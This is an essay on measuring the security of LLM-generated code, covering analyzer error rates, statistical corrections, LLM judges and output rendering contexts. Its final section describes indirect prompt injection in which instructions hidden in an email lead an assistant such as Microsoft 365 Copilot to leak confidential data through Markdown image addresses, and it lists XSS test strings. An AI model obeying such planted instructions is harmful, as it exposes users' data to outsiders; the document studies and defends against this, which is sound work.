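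Precision stays at 56% throughout. So RiskyPy is decent evidence that about half of the analyzers' flags on such tasks are false alarms, by that judge's standard, but the 86% shouldn't be read as a false positive rate for ordinary code. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that RiskyPy is built in a way that favors analyzers, but they still conclude that flags are "barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code". BaxBench supports that claim better, but they picked it because its most common alert contradicts the specification, which makes it an unusually hard case for analyzers.

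SecEvalPlus has the opposite problem, as it failed to flag 206 insecure programs. Nine of its 12 flags were right, but 12 is too few to estimate its precision reliably.

### Why the figures disagree

Precision tends to be lower under stricter tests of whether a flag is correct. It was 96% when the target was an insecure practice. When reviewers looked for a particular CWE class, it was 67% for CodeQL and 52% for Semgrep. It was 48% when a judge required a flaw that someone could exploit in the context of the task, and 39% when the test was a working exploit. The studies used different tools, models and tasks, so this pattern is only suggestive, and the 75% precision on SecEvalPlus doesn't fit it.

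*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports precision near the top of this range, 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep, from an expert audit of projects written by language models. The paper describes the audit as a check of exploitability and reachability, but the expert counted a flag as correct if the code violated the definition of its CWE class, which code can do without being exploitable. The expert reviewed only flagged code, so the audit can't measure recall or the false positive rate.

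Differences in the base rate, the share of programs that are insecure, account for some of the disagreement even when the tool stays the same. If Semgrep had the 54% recall and 32% false positive rate found in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, its precision would be 87% on a set where 80% of programs are insecure and 16% on one where 10% are. In the studies whose published figures allow the base rate to be calculated, it ranges from 39% to 87%. Such high rates are unsurprising because the tasks mostly target known weaknesses. A company that scans routine code probably has a lower base rate, so a larger share of its alerts would be false alarms.

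### Working back from flags to insecure programs

Lunghi and colleagues report that on 79.8% of SecEvalPlus tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash without any guidance wrote a working program that no analyzer flagged, while on 31.4% it wrote a working program that the oracle considered secure. The corresponding figures are 43.3% and 38.9% on BaxBench, and 10.0% and 52.5% on RiskyPy. Scoring by flags therefore greatly overstates the model's performance on SecEvalPlus and greatly understates it on RiskyPy. The BaxBench score is roughly right, even though the flags there carry no information about which applications are exploitable.

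If the check's error rates are known, simple algebra can recover the true share of insecure programs. Let t be that share, a the flagged share, r the recall and q the false positive rate. Flags come from insecure programs that the check catches and secure programs that it flags by mistake:

a = r·t + q·(1 − t)

Subtracting q from both sides gives a − q = (r − q)·t, and so

t = (a − q) / (r − q)

The true share is the flagged share minus the false positive rate, all divided by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from a hand-labeled calibration set. The formula also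 applies to pattern rules.

The correction can fail badly when models write in different styles. Suppose two models each write insecure code 20% of the time, and a check catches 80% of the insecure programs from both. Model A uses more system calls than model B, all as documented, so the check wrongly flags 30% of A's secure programs and only 10% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs | 20% | 20% |
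| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Flagged programs | 40% | 24% |
| Corrected with the model's own false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected with a pooled false positive rate of 20% | 33% | 7% |

Before any correction, A looks much worse than B. Correcting with each model's own false positive rate removes the difference, since (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) and (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) both equal 0.20. Correcting with the pooled rate makes the comparison worse than no correction, because it subtracts the same amount from both scores and then divides by 0.6, which widens the false gap from 16 points to 27. The average of the two corrected scores is still 20%, so a pooled rate can be fine for estimating how insecure the models are as a group, but not for ranking them.

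The analyzer makes mistakes on every model's code, so comparing models is safer than measuring a single one only if it errs at similar rates on all of them. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities* depends on this condition when it treats its results as conservative, partly because it compares rates between models and doesn't count total vulnerabilities.

Lunghi and colleagues' results on RiskyPy suggest that the false positive rate varies between models. It was 86% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash but about 71% for Qwen2.5-72B (54 of 76 secure programs) and 70% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (16 of 23). DeepSeek looks like the least secure of the three by flags, with 90% of its working programs flagged against 77% and 75% for the Qwen models. But the judge found 45% of DeepSeek's working programs insecure, against 58% and 57%, which makes it the most secure by that measure.

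Correcting these scores with error rates pooled across the three models gives impossible values. With the pooled recall of 86% and false positive rate of 79%, the formula gives an insecure share of 148% for DeepSeek and −30% for Qwen2.5-72B.

### When the correction breaks down

Those impossible results come from a small denominator, r − q. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this difference as Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality, and warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. For DeepSeek on RiskyPy, J is under 8 percentage points, so a one-point error in the flagged share moves the corrected share by about 13 points. On BaxBench, J is slightly negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the estimator assumes recall is above the false positive rate; otherwise, there is no sensible answer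 to recover.

Measuring the error rates of even a decent check takes a fair number of labels. If someone labels 50 random programs from model A to measure the check's error rates, about 40 of them will be secure, and with so few, a measured false positive rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 points. With everything else known exactly, false positive rates from 16% to 44% give corrected shares from 38% to −11%, when the true share is 20%.

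Error rates measured on one set of outputs may not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labeled pairs of review comments to correct a classifier's results on 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs of human comments, which the labeled set did not. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over plausible but untested. Reusing one calibration set for several coding models requires the same kind of assumption. It seems especially shaky for pattern rules, because how often the rules misfire can depend on which libraries a model prefers.

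Recall and the flagged share must also be measured in the same units. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on language-model judges of customer transaction agents, combined recall per defect pattern with a flagged share per conversational turn, and for that reason called its correction an order-of-magnitude illustration. A study of code could easily make the same mistake by measuring a tool's recall on individual weaknesses and then applying it to the share of programs the tool flags. A program with three weaknesses gets flagged if the tool finds any one of them, so recall per program can be much higher than recall per weakness.

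*Catching One in Five* also argues that when a check reports no defects, nobody can bound the true defect rate without human labels. CodeQL's scores of nearly 100% in Dai and colleagues' study come close to this case. If a tool rarely flags either secure or insecure programs, a clean result does little to show which kind a program is.

A safer approach is to label a random sample from each model. The insecure share in that sample is already an unbiased estimate (assuming the labels are right), and flags can then serve to make it more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, called PPI++:

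estimate = insecure share in the labeled sample + λ × (flagged share in the full set − flagged share in the labeled sample)

If the labeled sample has a smaller share of flagged programs than the full set, the method raises the estimate slightly. The weight λ is chosen to reduce the variance, so it should be close to zero when flags are only weakly related to insecurity. On RiskyPy, the estimate would then depend almost entirely on the labels. This avoids the impossible values above, but it requires labeling programs from every model in the comparison, which is the work that automated checks were meant to save.

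### A ranking without error rates

Many comparisons of coding tools don't measure how often the detector is wrong on each tool's code. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python prompts to seven coding tools, all now old, and counted 995 vulnerabilities in the 567 resulting programs. CodeQL searched for six CWE classes, and GPT-4o, itself one of the tools under test, searched for another six. Morkonda and colleagues checked the findings by hand and removed duplicates, but acknowledge that false positives and negatives may remain. They don't report error rates by tool for either detector.

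Claude 3 had the most vulnerabilities in the reported totals, with 173, and CodeWhisperer had the fewest, with 98, followed by watsonx with 120. But 381 of the 995 vulnerabilities are in one class, CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information). Of those 381, 69% come from programs that start the web framework Flask in debug mode, which gives anyone who can reach the program a console for running code. CodeWhisperer never turned this mode on.

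Without CWE-200, CodeWhisperer still has the fewest vulnerabilities, with 63. Watsonx drops from second best to worst, with 103, and Claude 3 moves from last place to fourth, with 89. Removing the class shows how much the ranking depends on whether one pattern counts as a vulnerability, but it isn't a proper correction, since some of those findings are surely real. Debug mode is a serious vulnerability on a public server but normal when a developer is testing the application on a laptop, and the prompts included no information about the larger application.

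## Judging a call by its inputs, its documentation and its task

To decide whether Flask's debug mode is a vulnerability in one of those programs, a reviewer would need facts that the prompts left out, above all who can reach the application. Most calls that pattern rules flag have the same problem. A contextual judgement looks for the missing facts by asking five questions:

1. Who can control each argument, including the contents of any file it names?
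2. If an outsider can, does the data pass through a sanitizer that fits this sink?
3. What conditions of safe use does the official documentation state, and does the program meet them?
4. Does the task require this behavior?
5. With whose privileges does the code run, and what would an attacker gain?

If only the programmer controls the arguments, there is nothing to inject, and the other questions on the list matter much less. The list suits calls that receive data, but it wouldn't reveal a missing check, like the one in the invoice example, unless the reviewer also asked what each user should be allowed to do.

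### Calls A and B

Suppose an employee asks a model for a public status page that shows whether nginx is running and lets visitors check whether another machine answers. Call A checks nginx, and call B checks the other machine, with `host` taken from a web form. The last column of the table shows the repair that MITRE recommends for call B.

| Question | Call A | Call B | `run(["ping", host])` |
|---|---|---|---|
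| Who controls the arguments? | the programmer | any visitor | any visitor |
| Is there a fitting sanitizer? | none needed | no | none needed, as no shell runs |
| Does it meet the documented conditions? | yes | no, nothing quotes special characters | yes |
| Does the task require it? | yes | the ping, but not the shell | yes |
| What does an attacker gain? | nothing | commands with the web server's privileges | a ping to a machine of their choice |

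The task doesn't justify call B, because visitors need the ping, not the shell. But a task can itself require something dangerous. If the employee had asked for a page that runs any command a visitor types, a program that did so would follow the task and still be exploitable. The fourth question is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether to fix the program or the request.

The repaired call still has two problems. A visitor can make the server ping machines inside the company's network, which outsiders normally can't reach, and learn which ones exist. Whether that counts as a vulnerability depends on which machines the employee wanted visitors to check. On Linux, `ping` also runs until something stops it, so each request could tie up part of the server indefinitely unless the programmer adds a packet limit or a timeout. Bandit flags this call twice, but not for either of these problems.

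Argument injection is harmless here. `ping` would treat a value that begins with a dash as an option, so it would have no destination and would exit with an error. The same injection could be serious with a program like `tar`, which has options that start other programs.

### A sanitizer for this sink

`shlex.quote` makes a host name safe for a Unix shell, but it isn't the right protection for a Windows shell, a database query or a web page. Farris reported in *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS* that Python's documentation recommended the function without mentioning that it works only on Unix.

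The position of the sanitized value matters too:

```python
subprocess.run("ping '" + shlex.quote(host) + "'", shell=True)
```

Here the programmer has put quotation marks around a value that `shlex.quote` already quotes, so the two pairs cancel out. If `host` holds `example.org; cat /etc/passwd`, the shell reads an empty quoted string, then the unquoted host name, and runs what follows the semicolon as a new command. A data-flow query that lists `shlex.quote` as a sanitizer, or a reviewer who checked only that a sanitizer was present, would probably pass this call.

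### What documentation settles

A documented call can still be unsafe. Python's `pickle` module converts objects into bytes and back ("unpickling"). The Python documentation warns that the module "is not secure", that programs should unpickle only trusted data, and that malicious data can execute code in the process. A web application that calls `pickle.loads` on whatever a visitor sends ignores this warning and lets any visitor run code on the server, even though the function is documented. A program that unpickles a cache file it wrote itself, in a directory that nobody else can change, meets the condition of trusted data. The reviewer has to check whether the data in each call meets that condition.

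Documentation can also be incomplete. List-style calls are considered safe because Python's documentation says that `subprocess` never implicitly calls a shell, a passage aldwinaldwin (2019) quoted on Python's bug tracker. But zooba pointed out in *subprocess security considerations needs a Windows-specific exception* that Windows itself may start a shell when a program launches a `.bat` or `.cmd` file, and that this shell interprets the arguments. The passage was technically true, because Windows, not Python, calls the shell. A reviewer who relied on it to clear `run(["backup.bat", name])` on a Windows server could have missed an injection vulnerability. Python's security team found no safe way to detect such cases in the library without creating new problems, so the remedy was a warning in the documentation.

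A warning in a call's documentation doesn't prove that a program using the call is unsafe. Documentation writers address every possible reader, and Coghlan thought there was only so much they could do for "novice programmers being given tasks beyond their experience". The number of warnings on a page depends partly on editorial choices, so a reviewer should find the specific condition a warning describes and check whether the program meets it.

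### The backup script

The backup program that Dai and colleagues count as command injection is a harder case, because reasonable reviewers can answer the first question differently. The task asks for a function that runs "the provided backup shell script", and the generated code does so after checking that the file exists:

```python
def task_func(script_name, log_file):
    ...
    result = subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])
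```

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B generated the code with CodeGuard+, a method that steers a model toward secure code during generation. CodeQL reported nothing, even with an extended set of rules for CWE-78. Dai and colleagues object that nothing checks the script for malicious commands.

They are right if the person who provides the script has fewer privileges than the program. For example, if a hosting company's customers upload backup scripts and the function runs them under the company's account, one customer's script could read the files of all the others. The argument list doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a shell from misinterpreting the file's name, and `bash` still executes everything inside the file. The label CWE-78 is also defensible, since MITRE's entry covers programs that let outside input choose the whole command.

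The flag is a false alarm if an administrator runs her own script on her own server, since she gains no access she didn't already have. GitHub describes nearly the same case in a guide to its Security Lab's auditing framework. Command injection in a command-line tool that exists to run users' scripts may be a bug, but it isn't a vulnerability, because anyone who can inject a command there can already run any script.

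Even when the administrator controls the argument, the call can be unsafe if her script is in a folder where other users can write. One of them could replace the script's contents and wait for her to run it. The function's code doesn't show who can write to that folder.

The task's wording seems to favor treating the flag as a false alarm. It mentions no customers or web service, and someone who can call a Python function can usually run their own Python code. The missing safeguard that Dai and colleagues point to also wouldn't work well, because a legitimate backup script reads private files, copies them to another machine and deletes old copies with the same commands a thief or vandal would use. The hosting company would do better to run each customer's script under that customer's own account.

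Dai and colleagues also report path traversal (CWE-22) in a program that creates a directory from outside input. Path traversal means escaping from a directory that the user is supposed to stay in. If the caller is free to choose any directory, there is no boundary to escape, so this label also depends on assuming that the caller's choice is restricted.

### Verdicts with conditions

Liu and Böhme (2026) argue in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* that asking whether a single function is vulnerable is not a valid way to test detectors. Their example is a function that uses a pointer without checking that it points to allocated memory, which is harmless if every caller checks first. A vulnerability check could state this assumption instead of guessing.

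The CREED system gives a language model one function and asks for an explanation. The model lists what the code does, infers what the developer must have assumed, judges whether each assumption is reasonable and works out when it would fail. For call B, such a report might read "vulnerable if anyone with fewer privileges than this process can choose `host`". Someone who knows the deployment could quickly check whether that is true.

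Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 recent vulnerabilities in ten programming languages, and it correctly explained 39. It produced 7.9 findings for every known vulnerability it matched, while the strongest competing method produced 11.3 and explained fewer vulnerabilities. These figures count every other finding as a false alarm, which overstates the wasted effort because many of CREED's looked reasonable to Liu and Böhme, but a reviewer would still have a lot to read.

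CREED classifies some assumptions as unreasonable regardless of context. Liu and Böhme write that any code relying on such an assumption is vulnerable. One vulnerability was in a function that let users cancel any payment on the same website, including other people's. This vulnerability was real, but the general claim seems too strong for a check that reads one function, because a caller could verify who owns the payment before calling the function.

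Conditional reports don't produce a benchmark score by themselves. Before anyone can count secure programs, somebody has to decide which conditions hold.

### What a language-model judge needs in its prompt

A language model can read the task and the documentation as well as the code, so it can in principle work through all five questions. Whether it answers them correctly depends heavily on the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code*, a guide from May 2026, the most common cause of false positives is that the model gets the trust boundaries wrong. It may flag code as if an attacker controlled a configuration file that only trusted people can edit. It may also treat a public service as internal and miss a real vulnerability.

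Anthropic recommends writing a threat model and keeping it with the code. It should list the entry points, what the team trusts, and which vulnerabilities the team doesn't care about and why. Anthropic suggests having a model draft it from the code, the code's history and past vulnerabilities, and then interview someone who knows the system.

The evidence for this advice is anecdotes from security teams, published by a company that sells the model. One team said 90% of its findings were exploitable when the threat model was well defined. Another had a 40% false positive rate even though its findings came with working exploits, because the developers who owned the code dismissed those attacks as outside their project's threat model. Better code analysis wouldn't have helped that team, since the scanner's definition of a vulnerability differed from the developers'.

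GitHub's framework collects context before it searches for flaws. A language model divides the repository into components and records what each is for, where outside data enters and what an ordinary user can do there. The record of what users can do is a baseline for the fifth question, since an attacker gains nothing by doing what any user may do. The model then suggests likely types of vulnerability and, in a final step that starts with a fresh context, checks each suggestion against the code.

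The prompt for the final step requires a realistic attack scenario with file names and line numbers, and it rules out scenarios that begin with stolen credentials. An issue counts only if an attacker gains privilege through an action that the component isn't meant to allow. The model may also conclude that there is no vulnerability.

GitHub reported more than 80 vulnerabilities found this way, including many of a kind that pattern rules would miss. In Outline, a tool for shared documents, someone with permission to edit a document could give a group they belonged to administrator rights over it. The code checked for permission to update the document instead of permission to manage its users. To detect this, the model had to distinguish between the purposes of the two permissions.

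A judge in a benchmark typically gets only a task description and a short program, and can't interview the program's owner. Whoever runs the benchmark could add a sentence about the deployment, such as "a public web server calls this function with form data", and allow "depends on the caller" as an answer. Otherwise, the judge has to assume an attacker, and two judges may assume different ones.

### A panel with a final judge

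Some studies keep the analyzer and use language models only to review its alerts. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 105 tasks from real Java repositories. CodeQL scans each generated program, and a program without alerts counts as secure. If there is an alert, several "voter" models review the code and CodeQL's report, and each outputs its reasoning. A final judge then reviews their arguments. If it classifies the alert as false with a confidence above 0.5, the program also counts as secure.

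Wang and colleagues tested this on 89 alerts that people had reviewed by hand. The counts in the table follow from their published percentages.

| Stage | Real vulnerabilities kept (of 40) | False alarms kept (of 49) | Precision from these counts | Published precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 40 | 49 | 45% | 44.9% |
| With three voters | 34 | 20 | 63% | 63.0% |
| With the final judge | 39 | 11 | 78% | 81.7% |

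The voters removed more than half of the false alarms but also dismissed six real vulnerabilities. The final judge recovered five of those and removed nine more false alarms. It may do better than a vote because it can side with one voter who has a good argument over two who have bad ones.

The last row contains an error. A precision of 81.7% would require about nine remaining false alarms, but the stated reduction of 77.6% leaves 11, which limits precision to 78%. With either figure, the panel is clearly better than CodeQL alone, at least on these 89 alerts.

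The published recall of 98% means that the panel kept 98% of the real vulnerabilities that CodeQL had flagged. The panel reviews only CodeQL's alerts, so it can't correct CodeQL's misses. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, CodeQL found 34% of the insecure programs. If a panel kept 98% of those, the overall recall would be about 33%. The method is therefore better suited to analyzers that raise many false alarms than to analyzers that miss many vulnerabilities.

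### When experts disagree

Validating a judge means comparing it with people, who may not agree with each other. The two engineers who labeled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues agreed on 33, or 66%. Given how many programs each of them called secure, they would have agreed on 46.8% by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore

(66.0 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8) = 0.361

Much of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold for calling a program secure. One engineer called 30 programs secure and the other 17, so they would have disagreed on at least 13 even if they had ranked all 50 in the same order. With those totals, kappa couldn't have been higher than about 0.51.

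Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers reached 0.94, but on a narrower question. They checked each program for one class of weakness, while Lunghi and colleagues' engineers looked for any vulnerability that someone could exploit "in the context of the task". If the task doesn't specify who calls the program, each engineer has to imagine a caller, and a stricter engineer may imagine a more hostile one. The studies also used different programs, so the difference in questions may not explain the whole gap.

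The judge, GPT-5.1, received the same definition. It agreed with the two engineers 74% and 72% of the time (kappas of 0.463 and 0.467). Lunghi and colleagues point out that it agreed with each engineer more often than they agreed with each other, and that its labels fall within their range of disagreement. This is reassuring, but the engineers' agreement with each other is a low standard. On the 17 programs on which they disagreed, the judge sided with one engineer nine times and the other eight times, about the split expected by chance.

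The published kappas are possible only if the judge called 29 of the 50 programs secure, almost the same number as the lenient engineer, though the two disagreed on 13 programs. The judge labeled 42% of the sample insecure, compared with 66% for the strict engineer. A benchmark that used the strict engineer's standard would make models look much worse for the same code.

One remedy is for experts to discuss their disagreements, as Wang and colleagues' two security engineers did when checking the vulnerabilities in their benchmark. This produces a single label, but the label may still rest on an unstated assumption. Recording the assumed caller beside each label would be more useful, because readers with a different deployment could then tell which labels to change.

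### Judges that reject correct code

Language-model judges can also raise far too many false alarms. The older judges that Dai and colleagues tested flagged nearly every secure program. Qwen2.5-72B flagged one program for leaking sensitive information through its logs, although the program had no logging code.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied a related tendency. They tested whether models can tell if code does what a task description asks, which is a question about correctness, not security. They collected more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each. They use "positive" to mean that the code is correct, the opposite of its meaning in a security check, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejects.

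The models judged programs under three prompts. One asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a verdict, then an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was "no". The table shows the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
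| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Asking for a fix raised the rejection rate for every model compared with asking for a verdict alone. Asking for an explanation but no fix had mixed effects. For GPT-4o, the longest prompt increased the number of correct programs rejected from 43 to 120 and reduced the number of buggy programs accepted from four to zero. Half of the programs in the set were buggy, and this tradeoff would be even worse with a smaller share of buggy programs.

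Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. Nearly half described a logic error that wasn't there, and 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Some of the rejections may be more reasonable than they look, since a vague task description can be read in more than one way. But inventing a requirement resembles the mistake Anthropic describes, in which a model invents an attacker who controls a trusted file.

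These results seem to conflict with GitHub's advice to demand a detailed attack scenario. The order of the steps may explain this. Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks for the verdict first, so the model can only defend a decision it has already made, and asking for a fix implies that something needs fixing. GitHub's prompt lets the model report a vulnerability only if it has evidence, and allows it to find nothing. Comparing the two kinds of prompt directly on harmless code that pattern rules flag would test this explanation. Jin and Chen's experiment is also worth repeating with newer models, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was much less sensitive to the prompt than GPT-4o.

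### Results with newer models

Semgrep, which sells code analysis tools, has published two tests of models that search whole applications for vulnerabilities. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), two coding agents searched 11 open-source Python applications, and researchers checked all 445 findings. Only 14% of the findings from Claude Code (with Sonnet 4) and 18% of those from Codex (with o4-mini) were real vulnerabilities. Semgrep calls the share of findings that were wrong (86% and 82%) the "false positive rate", but that share is one minus precision.

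The agents' mistakes often involved the first two questions. They failed to trace data through several files, treated fixed data as if a user could change it, and missed sanitizers on the server. Claude Code often recommended safer database queries where the existing ones were already safe. Semgrep counted these as false positives but acknowledged that some of the changes would strengthen the code. A check for insecure practices might have counted them differently.

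Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports much higher precision for newer models. With a carefully tuned prompt, 71.4% of the findings from Claude Opus 4.8 were real, as were 68.8% of those from GPT 5.5. The prompt, the code and the method of checking all differed from the earlier test, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone. Recall was low, at 12.6% for Opus and 9.2% for GPT. Semgrep attributes this to models overlooking most of the places they should check, although they judge a given piece of code well. Its own product uses static analysis to list those places before the same Opus model examines them, and reached 43.5% recall at similar precision.

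The explanation favors the products Semgrep sells, and Semgrep's own researchers decided which vulnerabilities were real. The explanation is still plausible, but it matters less for a judge that reads one short program, because it doesn't have to choose where to look. Neither test measures how often a model clears a harmless call like call A after a pattern rule has flagged it.

The same model can also give different answers about the same code. In the 2025 test, three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. GitHub warns that a second run of its framework can produce entirely different results, and recommends several runs, possibly with different models. Repetition helps people hunting for vulnerabilities, since they can check every new finding. Benchmark designers, however, have to decide beforehand whether a program that the judge flags in one run out of three counts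 as insecure.

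## Rendering context: what happens when the output is displayed

A model's reply can do harm even if nobody runs it. Chat windows, web pages and terminals all interpret the text they display, each by different rules. A string is dangerous only if the program that receives it does more than show the characters. A check must therefore take into account the rendering context, which is the program that will interpret the output and the output's position in that program's input.

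Security testers often use this harmless string:

```html
<script>alert(1)</script>
```

In HTML, the language of web pages, `<script>alert(1)</script>` is a script that opens a small box containing the number 1. If the box opens on a page that displays other people's text, an attacker could run a harmful script there. This flaw is called cross-site scripting (XSS), and MITRE lists it as CWE-79.

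| Where the string lands | What happens | Does the box open? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text file | The editor shows the characters | No |
| Code block on a web page, escaped | The browser shows the characters | No |
| Web page, unescaped, as the page loads | The browser runs the script | Yes |
| Quoted HTML attribute, such as `value="..."` | The browser stores the string as the attribute's value | No |
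| Template engine, as a value with escaping on | The engine escapes the string and the browser shows the characters | No |
| Template engine, as part of the template | The engine copies the string into the page and the browser runs it | Yes |
| Terminal | The terminal prints the characters | No |

Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that only display them, such as `&lt;` for `<`. The string in the second row is safe because it is escaped. If a chat client put the raw string between the HTML tags for a code block, the browser would still run it.

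The third row depends on how the string reaches the page. Browsers run a script tag they find while loading a page, but not one that the page's code inserts later through the `innerHTML` property. A chat client that adds messages this way would pass the test but could still be vulnerable, because other HTML inserted the same way, such as an image tag with an error handler, can run code.

In the fourth row, the attribute's value ends at the next quotation mark, and the test string has none. A different string could close the value with a quotation mark and add a new attribute that runs code, without using angle brackets or the word "script". The `srcdoc` attribute holds a whole HTML document for a frame inside the page. The test string would run there even after ordinary escaping, because the browser decodes the value before reading it as HTML. A sandboxed frame could prevent this.

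A template engine fills values into a page a developer has already written. It has its own syntax, so it evaluates some strings that a browser would just display as text. For example, Jinja2, a Python template engine, replaces `{{ 7*7 }}` with 49 if the string is part of the template.

### Escaping for the position

Standard HTML escaping replaces angle brackets, ampersands and quotation marks. This protects ordinary text and most quoted attributes, but it doesn't change any of the values below because they contain none of those characters.

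| Position | Value | Effect | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link address, `href="..."` | `javascript:alert(1)` | The box opens when someone clicks the link | Allow only approved types of address, such as `https:` |
| Script, `var n = ...;` | `alert(1)` | The box opens as the page loads | Encode the value as a quoted JavaScript string |
| Style, `color: ...;` | `red; background: url(https://example.org/x)` | The browser contacts example.org | Accept only color names and codes |

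Developers often choose the wrong protection even when they remember to use one. *ScriptGard*, an analysis of a web application with over 400,000 lines of code, found sanitizers that didn't match their context and values sanitized several times in inconsistent ways. *DjangoChecker* (2020) tracked untrusted data through eight mature applications built on Django, a Python web framework, and used a model browser to determine where the data ended up. It found previously unknown flaws in seven of them. These mistakes resemble the misplaced `shlex.quote`.

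Web frameworks can choose the escaping automatically, but many have done it badly. Weinberger, Saxena and colleagues (2011) found a wide gap between what 14 commercially used frameworks provided and what eight large applications needed. In *Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers*, Samuel, Saxena and Song (2011) complained that most frameworks with automatic escaping applied the same sanitizer everywhere, which gave developers "a false sense of security".

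Their alternative tracks the position of each value. In one example, a template displays a contact's picture. If the contact has a name, the template puts the picture's link after a question mark inside a longer address. Otherwise, the link is the whole address. In the first case, the program has to encode characters such as slashes. Doing so in the second case would break the link, and the program has to check the type of address instead. The contact's name also appears both inside the address and as text beside the picture.

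Samuel and colleagues gave each variable a label, called a context type qualifier, that records the positions where its value is safe to insert. When a developer compiles a template, the system works out these labels along every path through the code and inserts the matching sanitizers. It leaves the few cases that depend on run-time behavior until the template runs. The system sanitizes only the untrusted values, because sanitizing a whole web address could strip out slashes and question marks that the developer wrote.

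"Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers" describes a way to choose the sanitizer for each value automatically, based on where the value will appear in the page. The paper adds this method to Closure Templates, which Google used in Gmail and Google Docs, and tests it on 1,035 existing templates. The method slowed demanding benchmarks by 3% to 9.6%, while parsing all output at run time slowed them by 78% to 510%.

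Templates are easier to protect than chat replies because a trusted developer wrote their fixed parts, whereas the model wrote the entire chat reply. Escaping the whole reply would be safe, but the reader would lose the headings, lists and links. Many chat clients therefore accept a simpler markup language, Markdown, and convert it to HTML. This removes some dangers if the client also blocks raw HTML, but Markdown has active elements too.

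### An image that sends data

In Markdown, `![chart](https://example.org/chart.png)` displays a picture. The client converts it to an HTML image, and the browser requests the picture from example.org without waiting for a click. If the address also contains text from the conversation, whoever runs example.org receives that text. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes this as one way to steal a user's data. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, and the model treats them as instructions from the user.

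Researchers at Aim Security found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' emails and files, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an outsider only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, the reply could include an image whose address contained confidential information, and the client would request that address. Copilot removed outside links written in the usual Markdown syntax but missed those written in a less common syntax. The client also restricted where images could come from, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses for it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before its public disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

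The same reply would be harmless in a client that doesn't load the image. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) states that Gemini won't render external images, which makes this kind of leak "not applicable to Gemini". That is Google's own claim, but the reasoning is sound for leaks through images.

Companies have fixed similar flaws by changing what the client does with the output. Microsoft dealt with the problem in Bing Chat in May 2023 by sending browsers a policy that generally prevented images from loading, according to the Embrace The Red security blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. *Trust No AI* (2024) notes that Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer rendering links. Microsoft calls such defenses deterministic because they can guarantee that a particular attack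 fails whatever the model writes. Training or prompting a model to ignore hidden instructions only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, defines the general problem in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. The problem includes scripts in browsers, as well as output that an application runs in a shell, sends to a database as a query or uses to build a file path. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and encoding its output for the place where the application will use it.

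By this definition, the flaw is in the application. When a user asks for a JavaScript tutorial, the model is right to include a script tag, and the client should display the example without running it.

### Parsing the output as the renderer would

A check of displayed output can follow four steps:

1. Identify the renderer, its settings and the position of the output. An example is a chat client that converts Markdown to HTML, blocks raw HTML and loads images from any site.
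2. Parse the output with that renderer's grammar, preferably using the same software. Browsers parse unusual HTML in different ways, which is why Samuel and colleagues accept only templates whose fixed parts major browsers read alike.
3. List everything that becomes active, such as scripts, links, control codes and images that load by themselves.
4. Compare the list with what the product allows.

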